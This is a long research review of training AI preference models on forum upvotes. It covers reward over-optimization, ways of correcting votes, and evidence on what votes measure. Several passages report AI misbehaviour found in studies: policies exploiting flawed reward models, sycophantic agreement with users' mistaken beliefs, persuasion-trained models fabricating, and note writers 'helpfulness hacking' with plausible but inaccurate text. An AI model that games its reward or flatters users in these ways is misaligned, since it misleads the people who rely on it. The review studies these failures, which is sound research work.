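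A preference model's accuracy on human-written stories was a poor guide to the ratings of a policy trained on its choices. One model with 4 billion parameters, which reasoned in writing before choosing, matched the stand-in on 83% of pairs of human-written stories. The policy trained on its choices rose to a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training. An untrained model of the same size and type matched the stand-in on only 60% of pairs, but its policy ended higher, at 542. Preference models that chose without written reasoning were less accurate on human stories but led to higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons, including 961 at the 4-billion size. The two types also differed in how they were trained, so written reasoning may not be the cause of the difference in peaks.

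These ratings don't measure quality in the sense of $q$, because the stand-in was also trained on votes. If it learned the voters' preference for punchlines, it rates answers higher for adding them. The fall from 803 to 501 was a failure by the voters' own standard, to the extent that the stand-in had learned it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their experiments, which leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

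### What better models and KL penalties can repair

There are therefore two separate gaps, one between the preference model and the votes, and one between the votes and quality. Research on over-optimization has mostly measured the first, or its equivalent for other labels, and that gap does shrink with scale. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as preference models grew. Raychev and colleagues found that larger verdict-only models kept improving a policy with 4 billion parameters, even when they were bigger than the policy.

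More comparisons help too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. They checked the part about data with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. By this rule, going from 100,000 comparisons to WorldPM's 15 million raises the ceiling by only about a fifth. The rule also suggests stopping at a divergence of around $\log M$, roughly 17 for 15 million pairs. That figure fits best-of-N sampling better than reinforcement learning, which in Gao and colleagues' experiments used up far more divergence for the same improvement.

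None of this changes the gap between votes and quality. In the worked example, quality could fall even with a preference model that scored exactly what voters reward. More data and larger models would bring a real preference model closer to that case.

Leaving out the preference model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and decline in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that models kept from exploiting one simple feature can still exploit others.

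Under the normal distributions assumed above, the ideal policy with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ shifts expected quality by $\text{Cov}(q,r)/\lambda$. A heavier penalty makes the shift smaller but cannot change its sign. Similarly, Gao and colleagues observed that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage but leaves the faulty reward unchanged.

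How well the penalty works depends on how common very large errors in the score are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if error is independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough, relaxing the penalty can raise quality without limit. If very large errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies earn an enormous score with almost no divergence and no gain in quality. The public preference models they tested seemed to have the safer kind of distribution. But they doubt that error is independent of quality in practice, and this independence is what is disputed in the case of votes.

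The penalty can still help. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on general instructions, its answers beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. Their own method, which steers training away from places where the reward changes abruptly, reached 59.2%. The same AI model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the gains show closer agreement with that model. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method may favor a region where the reward is wrong but changes smoothly. If most of a forum's voters preferred assured answers, the reward would probably have this flaw, because every such answer would score a little higher, with no abrupt change for the method to avoid.

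### Whether appeal and quality conflict

The severe version of the argument holds only if appeal conflicts with quality, and the evidence for that is mixed. Shapira and colleagues measured the conflict for one kind of appeal, agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to a correct answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. They then scored the replies with public preference models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than the correct ones.

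They next applied best-of-N sampling to ordinary answers. Drawing more samples made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the preference model had scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. In their theory, this effect almost disappears when the policy already gives nearly the same verdict every time, whatever the user suggests. They did not test models trained only on votes, so the share of prompts where agreement scores higher could be larger or smaller for those models.

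Their general result, which does not assume normal distributions, shows a weakness in the simple example. A trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is now the strength of optimization. As $\beta$ grows, this correlation depends more on the highest-scoring answers. A few flattering answers with exceptional scores could then reverse the drift, even if correct answers score higher on average. Best-of-16 sampling might therefore look harmless on a question where strong optimization with reinforcement learning would be harmful.

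Preference models may also give appeal more weight than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers built to differ in a stylistic bias and found that the model's choice conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. If voters like a little polish and the preference model rewards a lot of it, the spread in $a$ is wider than voters' taste alone would make it.

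However, some of the features that make answers appealing also make them better. Lambert argues in his lecture that style has lasting value to readers, and gives the example of preference training that reorganizes a long block of text under headings while keeping the same facts. A critic who counts clear layout as mere appeal will overestimate how superficial vote-trained models are. WorldPM's shift toward shorter answers also counts against the argument, because padding would have been an easy way to look thorough.

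*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) suggests that the conflict between appeal and honesty depends partly on how developers design the reward. Training models only on how far they shifted people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behavior, including fabrication. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took account of the methods used improved both persuasiveness and alignment. The two improved together only after the researchers added information about honesty, which the original reward lacked and a bare vote total also lacks.

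### When votes are only the starting point

The argument also assumes that the policy trains directly against the vote-based score. In preference model pretraining, the preference model learns from votes and is then fine-tuned on a smaller set of comparisons before the policy trains against it. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much of the voters' taste remains after fine-tuning.

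Suppose that tuning leaves quality alone and shrinks the weight on appeal to $w$, so that $r = q + wa$. With the same variances and 16 samples as before, the expected change in quality is:

| Weight on appeal ($w$) | Appeal and quality uncorrelated | Covariance of −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.25 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| 0 | +1.8 | +1.8 |

Even in the case of conflict, quality stops falling once $w$ drops below 0.83. Halving the weight turns a small loss in quality into a gain as large as in the original uncorrelated case. Fairly modest tuning could therefore defeat the severe version of the argument. The modest version still holds at half weight, where appeal rises by twice as much as quality in both columns.

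However, tuning could leave $w$ unchanged or raise it if the people who make the later comparisons also like assured and agreeable answers. We cannot infer $w$ from how well a preference model, such as Llama 2's helpfulness model, agrees with voters. A model that scored answers only on quality would also predict many votes correctly, because voters often pick the better answer.

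## The case for correcting votes before training on them

Some researchers accept that raw vote totals are misleading but think developers can correct them. A comment's total depends not only on its quality but also on when it appeared, which community read it and which members happened to vote. These researchers propose removing those influences, or adding information that votes lack, before training a preference model on the totals. Most of the corrections tried so far record more accurately what people approved of, but people can still approve of a wrong answer.

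### Discounting an early start

The first comments on a Reddit thread collect votes before later ones exist, so they tend to get higher scores even when they are no better. To correct for this, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) includes a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one was posted later. Suppose one comment was posted at nine o'clock and another at noon. If the noon comment leads by 55 points to 40, SHP keeps the pair, because the winner had less time to collect votes. If the nine o'clock comment leads by the same margin, SHP leaves the pair out, because the three extra hours might explain the lead.

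Stanford's notes on the dataset describe further precautions. Its creators chose large subreddits where members value answers for being helpful and where answers have some objective basis. They excluded comments by moderators and by the person who asked the question. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the whole dataset predicted 72% to 73% of the held-out preferences.

Some evidence suggests that the timing rule helps. Fein and colleagues' small models predicted votes on short stories better when trained on data that followed such a rule than on data that didn't, but the training set that followed the rule was also larger.

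Votes still influence one another under the rule. Reddit displays scores to voters, and Stanford's notes warn that a high score attracts more upvotes. A late comment that gets a few lucky votes could therefore attract more, overtake an older comment and enter the dataset as the preferred answer. The notes also warn that the preferred comment may not be the more factual one. Moderators on r/AskHistorians expect answers to cite sources, but that subreddit supplies less than 1% of the pairs, while three subreddits about engineering, cooking and baking supply more than 40%.

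The rule also makes anything typical of late comments a predictor of the winner, because the later comment wins every pair. For instance, people who answer late can read the earlier answers first and may correct or add to them. A preference model could learn to reward answers that sound like corrections or additions, even where there is nothing to correct.

As a further correction, Stanford's notes suggest training only on pairs where the winner has at least twice the loser's score. This improved predictions by a model trained on cooking questions for most of the closer test pairs. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models learned about as much from narrow leads on Stack Exchange as from wide ones. The findings may be compatible, since the cooking model had to predict votes on the forum it was trained on, while Wang and colleagues tested their models on other people's judgments.

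### Filtering with another preference model

Wang and colleagues began their work on WorldPM suspecting that forum votes were very noisy, and they put considerable effort into removing the noise. They used an existing preference model, Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, to score both answers in each pair, and discarded the pairs in which the answer with fewer votes scored higher. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that this model ranked correctly.

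| Benchmark | Quora | Quora, filtered | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors' choices | 60.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| Checkable answers | 57.7 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 73.5 |

Quora's results improved greatly after filtering, while Stack Exchange's hardly changed, which fits Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. But the two forums' filtered results are also very similar. They were 15 points apart on RewardBench before filtering and within a point of each other afterwards, as one would expect if both models were now learning mainly from the filter.

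A further test on Stack Exchange data supports the same conclusion. The researchers grouped pairs by how strongly the filter agreed or disagreed with the voters, and trained a separate model on each group. The model trained on the strongest disagreements, which the filter discards, learned nearly the opposite preferences from the model trained on the strongest agreements, which it keeps. The first model chose correctly on only 15.8% of RewardBench's pairs, so reversing all its choices would have given 84.2%, close to the second model's 85.4%.

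Wang and colleagues conclude that filtering leads a model to adopt the filter's way of judging. They also argue that developers should treat the apparent contradictions in forum data as genuine human preferences and let the model find what those preferences have in common. The experiment supports the first conclusion much better than the second. The filter kept the pairs where it agreed with the voters and discarded those where it disagreed, so a model trained on the kept pairs learns the filter's choices, and one trained on the discarded pairs learns the reverse. Even if the votes had been random, sorting them this way would have produced two sets that taught opposite preferences.

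Filtering can remove votes for jokes or errors that the filter rates as bad answers, but not a bias that the filter shares with the voters. If both favor a confident tone, filtering keeps the pairs won by confident answers and drops some of the pairs won by hesitant ones, so confidence would predict the winner more reliably than before. Adding a second filter doesn't solve this if it has the same bias. When Wang and colleagues kept only pairs on which the voters and two leading preference models all agreed, the results were about the same as with one filter.

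### Learning one community at a time

Pooling votes from many forums gives the most weight to the communities that supply the most pairs, and it can average away real differences between communities. Stanford's notes advise developers to train and test on related subreddits, because a model trained on cooking questions is poor at predicting votes on car questions. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposed telling the model which community had voted by putting the subreddit's name in front of the question during training, so that the model can learn one set of preferences for r/Conservative and another for r/AskLiberal.

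The dataset has about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. It uses SHP's timing rule and includes only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's votes. It excludes pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other.

Giving preference models the subreddit's name improved their accuracy only slightly, by between 0.1 points on science and 1.2 points on gender and sexuality. One reason may be that the question often reveals the subreddit. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subreddit from the question alone, and found that naming the subreddit helped the policy most where the classifier's predictions were least certain.

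The effect on a policy's answers was larger. The researchers trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters directly on the pairs, with and without subreddit names, and asked GPT-4 which answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit. GPT-4 chose the model trained with subreddit names in 55% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the topic. Answers generated with a random subreddit's name won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with answers generated with the right one. Human judges preferred the model trained with subreddit names by 46.5% to 37.1%, and by 50.6% to 27.6% on r/Conservative.

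These judges were also predicting upvotes, and nobody asked them which answer was more accurate or more useful. The results show that the method removes some of the imprecision caused by pooling votes from different forums, but not that it brings votes closer to quality. Kumar and colleagues warn that a model fitted to one community may learn its stereotypes and reinforce an echo chamber. A *community prior*, a view that most of a forum's members already hold before reading an answer, would remain in the training signal and might become stronger, since votes from other forums would no longer dilute it. The method also treats each subreddit as if its members all had the same taste, because Reddit does not publish individual votes.

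Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, tried to learn a community's norms without using its votes. They represented each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. For a new question, they found the 150 most similar past questions and scored each new response by how densely the responses to those questions clustered around it. They checked the scores against votes from seven of SHP's subreddits. Voters preferred the higher-scoring response in 57% to 72% of pairs, compared with 49% to 68% when the scores came from a random sample of responses to any question. A preference model trained on votes matched voters' preferences in 65% to 80% of pairs.

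The reference set included responses that voters ranked lower as well as those they preferred, so the method measured how typical a response was. Typical responses tended to win, which suggests that votes partly reward fitting in, although good answers to the same question may also resemble one another. Gerard and Volkova caution against treating acceptance as endorsement, because acceptance reflects the values of the members most able or willing to take part. They then trained models on posts from eating disorder support communities. Experts and AI judges assessed the models' answers for relevance and authenticity, but an answer could do well on both and still give unsafe advice.

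Naming the community may not be enough for a model that doesn't already know that community's values. *VASTU* (2026) asked language models to pick out the comments that a subreddit votes into its top 5%, and in some conditions gave them labeled examples or a theory of human values. It reports that models struggle to recognize what communities value. Extra context can also do harm, as Scott and Roberts found when they added subreddit and time data to their karma reward.

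The developer of a general assistant also has to decide which community to name when a user asks a question. The developer could always name a forum with strict standards, such as r/AskHistorians, but Kumar and colleagues tested only the question's own subreddit and random ones.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Another correction looks for answers that people approve of even though they usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on the social media platform X in which volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the algorithm, which predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

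$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is large when the two match. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the approval the note gets regardless of viewpoint, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates all of these from past ratings. The raters' viewpoint numbers closely follow political ideology in practice, even though nobody labels the raters by party.

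A small example shows how the formula differs from a vote total. Suppose 80% of raters are on the left, with $f_u = -1$, and 20% are on the right, with $f_u = 1$, and all are equally generous. Note A is approved by 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and note B by 60% of each. By raw totals, A wins with 74% approval to B's 60%. The formula fits note A with $f_n = -0.4$ and $\mu + i_n = 0.5$, which gives back 0.9 for the left and 0.1 for the right. Both groups rate note B the same, so $f_n = 0$ and $\mu + i_n = 0.6$. With the viewpoint term removed, B wins by 0.6 to 0.5, whatever the sizes of the two groups. The real algorithm also pulls scores toward zero when there are few ratings, which this example ignores.

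Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed using this score as a reward for training models to write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A preference model would predict how different types of rater would respond to a draft, the system would calculate the expected $i_n$ from those predictions, and the policy would learn to raise it.

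Their own main worry is "helpfulness hacking", in which models become good at writing notes that seem neutral and well supported but are inaccurate. This risk exists because the notes raters approve aren't always accurate, and it may grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They also expect a model trained only to maximize the score to settle into a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high scores to prevent blandness. To help raters catch persuasive errors, they suggest using AI systems that argue for and against a note.

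Before AI writers arrived, notes that passed the agreement test were mostly reliable. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed, and in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. However, those notes were written by volunteers who had not been trained to maximize a predicted rating. As with over-optimization generally, a score that works well for selecting among ordinary notes may work less well as a training target.

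X now uses something close to the proposal. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a version of the language model Grok further trained on Community Notes data. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, another predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful, and a third deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, the system wrote 52% of the notes that raters approved and X displayed. Its developers judge it by ratings, speed and views. These figures show that the system wins the cross-group approval it was designed to win, but they can't show whether helpfulness hacking has occurred.

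*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field test in which an AI writer posted 1,614 notes on X. The AI relied on web searches and instructions rather than training on ratings. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all rated its notes more favorably than human notes. They more often credited the AI notes with good sources and less often called them biased. But among ratings that were at least partly negative, a similar share marked the note as incorrect for AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%). As far as raters could tell, the AI's advantage came more from sourcing and neutral wording than from making fewer errors. Raters were also more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

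The same test shows that an early start still matters under this algorithm. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings by pulling them toward zero. 13% of the AI notes reached the threshold for display, compared with 18% of the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher on average.

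Cross-group scoring removes the advantage of belonging to the larger political camp, but not the mistakes or tastes that both camps share. If people on the left and right both trust a confident tone, a confident note earns a higher $i_n$. The algorithm also separates raters mainly by politics, so a note that impresses laypeople of every party but not the few expert raters would still score well. Because the algorithm needs to know who cast each vote, developers can't apply it to Reddit's published totals, though they can apply the timing rule.

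### Adding checks of fact

These corrections help a preference model identify true answers only as far as voters or a filter can already identify them. Developers can add separate checks for correctness, as they already do for mathematics, code and some factual claims. Wang and colleagues consider it an open question how best to combine these checks with a preference model.

How a developer combines scores for accuracy and popularity matters because a policy can trade one for the other. If the developer adds the two scores, a small gain in accuracy may count for less than a large gain in popularity, much as format outweighed correct mathematics in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment. The developer can instead give no credit for popularity to an answer with a detected error, so that popularity affects only the ranking of answers that pass the accuracy check.

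X uses gates of this kind in Collaborative Notes, where Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before anyone rates a draft, the system rejects it if it scores low on an AI estimate of accuracy. Once raters have judged a note helpful, the system rarely replaces it unless it proves inaccurate. De and colleagues analyzed 19,146 versions of these notes and found that Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim raised helpfulness scores the most.

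That is encouraging because it means raters rewarded at least some substantive corrections. But the scores still come from ratings, and the analysis of what raised the scores covers only 285 revisions. Collaborative notes also reached the threshold for display less often than notes written by humans alone or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

How well a gate works depends on its check. The Grok system that Miller and colleagues describe compares a post's images with those in the sources a note cites, which can expose a false claim about where a picture came from. X also requires new AI writers to include working links in at least 95% of their test notes, but a working link may not support the claim. An AI estimate of accuracy covers more kinds of claims, though it may miss errors that are common in the model's own training data. Many of assistants' answers also contain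 little to check. Advice about whether to leave a job can pass every factual check and still be glib or flattering, and votes alone would determine the reward for those qualities.

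## What upvotes measure besides quality

How much developers should trust or correct votes depends on why people cast them. Research on Reddit, Stack Exchange and similar sites has found that vote totals also reflect luck, page layout and writing style. These influences are not equally serious for an assistant, because a preference model receives only the question and the answers. It can learn that voters like jokes, but not that an answer won because it was posted at a good time.

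### Why luck teaches no habit

Suppose that readers judging on merit alone would choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time. A preference model trained on many such pairs would learn to score A about 1.4 points higher. Now suppose that luck decides 30% of the pairs. A then wins 71% of the time, and the model still scores A higher, but by only 0.9 points. Luck adds no trait that a policy could imitate. It also weakens the other preferences in the data in much the same way, so it hardly changes their relative strength. The model does need more pairs to learn the same preferences, but a developer with 15 million pairs has enough.

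If the funnier of two otherwise equal answers wins 60% of the time, the reward model learns to add 0.4 points for humor. An assistant trained to maximize that reward can then gain those points on any question by being funny.

A model can still learn a habit from lucky votes when the luck favors one kind of text. One-liners are quick to write, so they may tend to arrive early and collect more votes. A model trained on those votes without the comments' arrival times can learn to favor one-liners. Even a developer who doesn't mind noise therefore has a good reason to use SHP's timing rule.

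### A false first vote

A comment's high score may show that it is good, or only that its first votes attracted more. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment that separated these explanations by giving randomly chosen comments a false vote. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news site that works much like Reddit. A false upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Later voters corrected the false downvotes. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on which votes happened to come first.

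*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes similar experiments on Reddit. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Another program did the same with new comments on posts that were gaining popularity. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final scores and subtracted their own votes.

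| Experiment | Effect of a false upvote | Effect of a false downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | +25% | later voters corrected it |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | no significant change in the average | −37% |

The experiments got different results for comments, probably because the sites display them differently. The site Muchnik and colleagues studied listed comments by date, so a vote changed a comment's score but not its position. On Reddit, votes also affect a comment's position, and a long thread shows only its top 200 comments unless the reader asks for more. Glenski and Weninger think that a single early downvote sometimes pushed a comment out of sight.

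Preference pairs from Reddit come mostly from comments, and the comment results are the less reliable ones. All three treatments should have been equally likely, but 35,704 comments got an upvote and 28,952 got no vote, a gap too wide for chance to plausibly explain. Statistical tests that compare ranks instead of averages also showed that the false upvotes made some difference.

*Talking to the crowd*, a 2015 analysis of six subreddits, reports that slightly more than half of Reddit's comments have exactly one point, which comes from the author's own automatic vote. One reader's vote can therefore decide which of two such comments a dataset labels as better.

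### How much of popularity is luck

*The anatomy of Reddit*, a 2018 review of research on the site, cites a finding that users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) selected articles on Hacker News, a similar site for programmers, that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Where they entered depended on which other articles were in the ranking at that moment. Articles that landed on the first page ended with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that landed on the second.

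Despite this, Stoddard concludes that popularity is a better guide to quality than earlier experiments had suggested. Stoddard recorded the votes and positions of articles on Reddit and Hacker News every ten minutes and estimated how many votes each would have received if the same number of people had seen every one. To check the method, Stoddard applied it to an experiment in which some listeners saw songs ranked by downloads and others saw them in random order. The method closely predicted the second group's preferences from the first group's downloads. The correlation between this estimate of quality and an article's actual score ranged from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Mediocre articles seldom became hits, and few good ones ended with low scores.

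These figures leave out articles that disappeared almost at once. Of about 5,000 submissions to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Preference data has the same limit, since comments that nobody voted on produce few usable pairs.

Stoddard also defines "quality" unusually, as the votes an article would get under equal exposure, which includes whatever taste voters have for catchy headlines or jokes. In terms of the earlier worked example, Stoddard measured $q + a$, quality plus appeal, and showed that luck does not overwhelm it. This supports the Qwen team's view that noisy votes carry a real signal, but it doesn't show how much of that signal is $q$.

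### Voting without reading everything

Voters often judge a post without reading all of it. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) used a browser extension to record the Reddit clicks of 309 volunteers for a year. The volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, and 73% of the time they had opened neither the post's content nor its comments. About a third of those who voted opened either one first for less than a fifth of their votes.

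This matters for pretraining text selected by votes on links, such as GPT-2's, because many of those voters may have approved a headline without seeing the page. It matters less for preference pairs because Reddit displays comments in full, so a reader can judge one without clicking. The volunteers also voted on comments about four and a half times as often as on posts.

People who can see the full text may still take shortcuts. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, analyzed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. They recorded the features of the competing answers just before each vote and tested which ones best predicted the voter's choice. The best predictors were an answer's position on the page and its share of all the words written in reply. The author's reputation, the number of links and the ease of reading hardly mattered. Position and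 word share mattered more as the number of answers grew, which suggests that voters read less of a long page carefully.

Once Burghardt and colleagues accounted for word share, the number of words had a slightly negative effect, so voters seem to have favored answers that took up more of the page than the other answers did. Longer answers may be better, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate voters' use of shortcuts from real differences in quality.

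A preference model is trained on the text of answers, which reveals their length but not their position on the page. Voters' use of length as a shortcut may therefore be one source of the preference for length that Wang and colleagues found on Stack Exchange. The shortcut also affects training data more than the site as a whole, because questions with many answers supply the most answer pairs, and voters relied on length most on those questions.

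Burghardt and colleagues also found that people were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. Anthropic's rule, which adds a point for acceptance, therefore counts the asker's opinion twice, once directly and again through the votes it attracted. This matters more because askers' choices followed position and length even more closely than voters' choices did. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that votes may be a better standard of quality than acceptance, which supports WorldPM's rule of treating the asker as one voter among many.

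### Wording that earns upvotes

*The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) is the largest study of how wording affects votes. It started with 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, written between May and September 2020. The researchers compared posts that scored in the top quarter for their subreddit that month with posts from the bottom half that appeared in the same subreddit on the same day. They also grouped posts by how likely each was to do well given its author's record, to avoid comparing a famous member's posts with a beginner's. They then estimated how much each feature of the wording changed a post's odds of success.

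The researchers ran the same analysis for awards and gold, which other users paid for. In the table, a value of 1.40 means the odds rise by 40% when a feature increases by one standard deviation, and a dash means they report no significant effect.

| Feature of the post | High score | Award | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for specific help | 1.43 | 1.15 | – |
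| Is easy to read | 1.40 | – | – |
| Has a large share of questions | 0.71 | 0.81 | – |
| Uses many conjunctions | 0.92 | 0.97 | – |
| Is toxic | 0.95 | – | – |
| Is dense and list-like | – | 0.93 | – |
| Mentions money | – | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Expresses sadness | 1.01 | – | 1.06 |
| Uses words about power | – | – | 0.94 |

For a post with a 25% chance of a high score, an odds ratio of 1.43 raises the chance to about 32%, and an odds ratio of 0.71 lowers it to about 19%. Most of the other effects change it by a percentage point or less. Numbers, comparisons and words such as "because" raise the chance slightly, and hedging lowers it slightly.

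Some of these features are part of good writing. Readers benefit from clear sentences and stated reasons, and few people would want an assistant to be more toxic. The reward for inviting discussion is more worrying, because it could teach a model to write *engagement bait*, wording meant to draw reactions without informing anyone. But the penalty for questions could discourage this, since bait is often phrased as a question. The label "invites broad discussion" is also uncertain, because the researchers first found a pattern in the posts' numerical representations and then inferred its meaning from the 30 posts at each extreme, with help from GPT-5.

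Goyal and colleagues compared their results with earlier surveys of 212 Reddit users and 115 moderators. Users most often said they valued the quality of the content, and moderators most often wanted to encourage considerate behavior. Voters reward clear writing and penalize toxicity, which fits both priorities. However, about 23% of the moderators also wanted more participation and discussion. Questions might seem a natural way to start a discussion, but posts full of them do badly. People who need help have to ask for it, and the researchers worry that voters penalize them for asking.

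The effects are causal only if no unmeasured factor influenced both wording and votes. Pictures could be one such factor, since the study looked only at text. A member who shows off a finished painting has no need to ask a question, and readers may be voting for the painting. The study also covers only posts, not replies. A post full of questions is usually a request for help, but a reply that asks what the person has already tried may be a good answer.

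In the same study, a model that used only features of the text could tell a high-scoring post from a low-scoring one about 65% of the time. Models trained on a single subreddit averaged 73%. Voters respond to wording, and their tastes differ between communities, but these features leave much of the outcome unexplained.

### Whether jokes win

Goyal and colleagues warn that communities may reward entertaining posts over informative ones, but they did not measure humor. The best evidence on humor comes from *ValueScope*, a 2024 study of the norms of Reddit communities, which compared three science forums: r/askscience, where moderators enforce strict rules; the related r/asksciencediscussion; and r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience. The strict forum showed a significantly stronger preference for humorous comments than the other two, even the parody. *ValueScope* suggests that a comment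 that follows the forum's rules and is also funny is usually very good.

If that is right, strict moderation may remove evidence that a preference model needs. Moderators remove jokes that don't answer the question, and Askell and colleagues excluded deleted comments from their Reddit data, which included r/askscience. The remaining data would show funny, informative answers beating dry ones, but would contain few examples of an empty joke losing. The policy could then learn to add jokes without learning that they must come with an answer. On the parody forum, where nearly everyone is joking, being funny may not make a comment stand out.

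*Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, a 2017 comparison of Reddit communities, found that comments more relevant to the post scored higher in every community and that voters commonly favored analytic, objective language, which is somewhat reassuring. Low-scoring comments often repeated what the community had already seen, and the study suggests that some were recycled jokes. Voters may therefore reward a joke at first and penalize it once it is familiar. A preference model that scores one answer at a time can't easily distinguish new jokes from old ones, because it has no record of what the forum recently read. A policy that writes the same successful joke for thousands of users would keep earning reward for it long after voters would have stopped upvoting it.

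These studies suggest that humor helps replies get upvotes on some forums, including serious ones, but they don't support a general rule that jokes get more upvotes than informative replies. None of them counts how often a joke outscores an informative reply to the same question.

### Votes compared with expert judgment

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether upvotes track quality. They hired experts in seven fields and showed them pairs of answers from r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians, one with many upvotes and one with fewer. The experts, who said they spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, preferred the answer with more upvotes 62.4% of the time on average.

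| Field | Experts who judged | Preferred the answer with more upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 80% |
| Biology | 3 | 76.7% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 70% |
| Economics | 2 | 60% |
| Law | 1 | 60% |
| Physics | 2 | 50% |
| Technology | 1 | 40% |

With only 65 pairs, the average could be off by about 12 points in either direction, and the figures for single fields are even less certain. The 40% for technology comes from one expert, who agreed with the voters on four pairs out of ten. The result for history fits the idea that strict moderation improves votes, but it is based on five pairs.

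Experts who judged the same pairs often disagreed with one another, so no set of votes could have matched them all, which partly explains why agreement was only 62%. As with the short stories Fein and colleagues studied, votes predicted outside readers' preferences only modestly better than chance.

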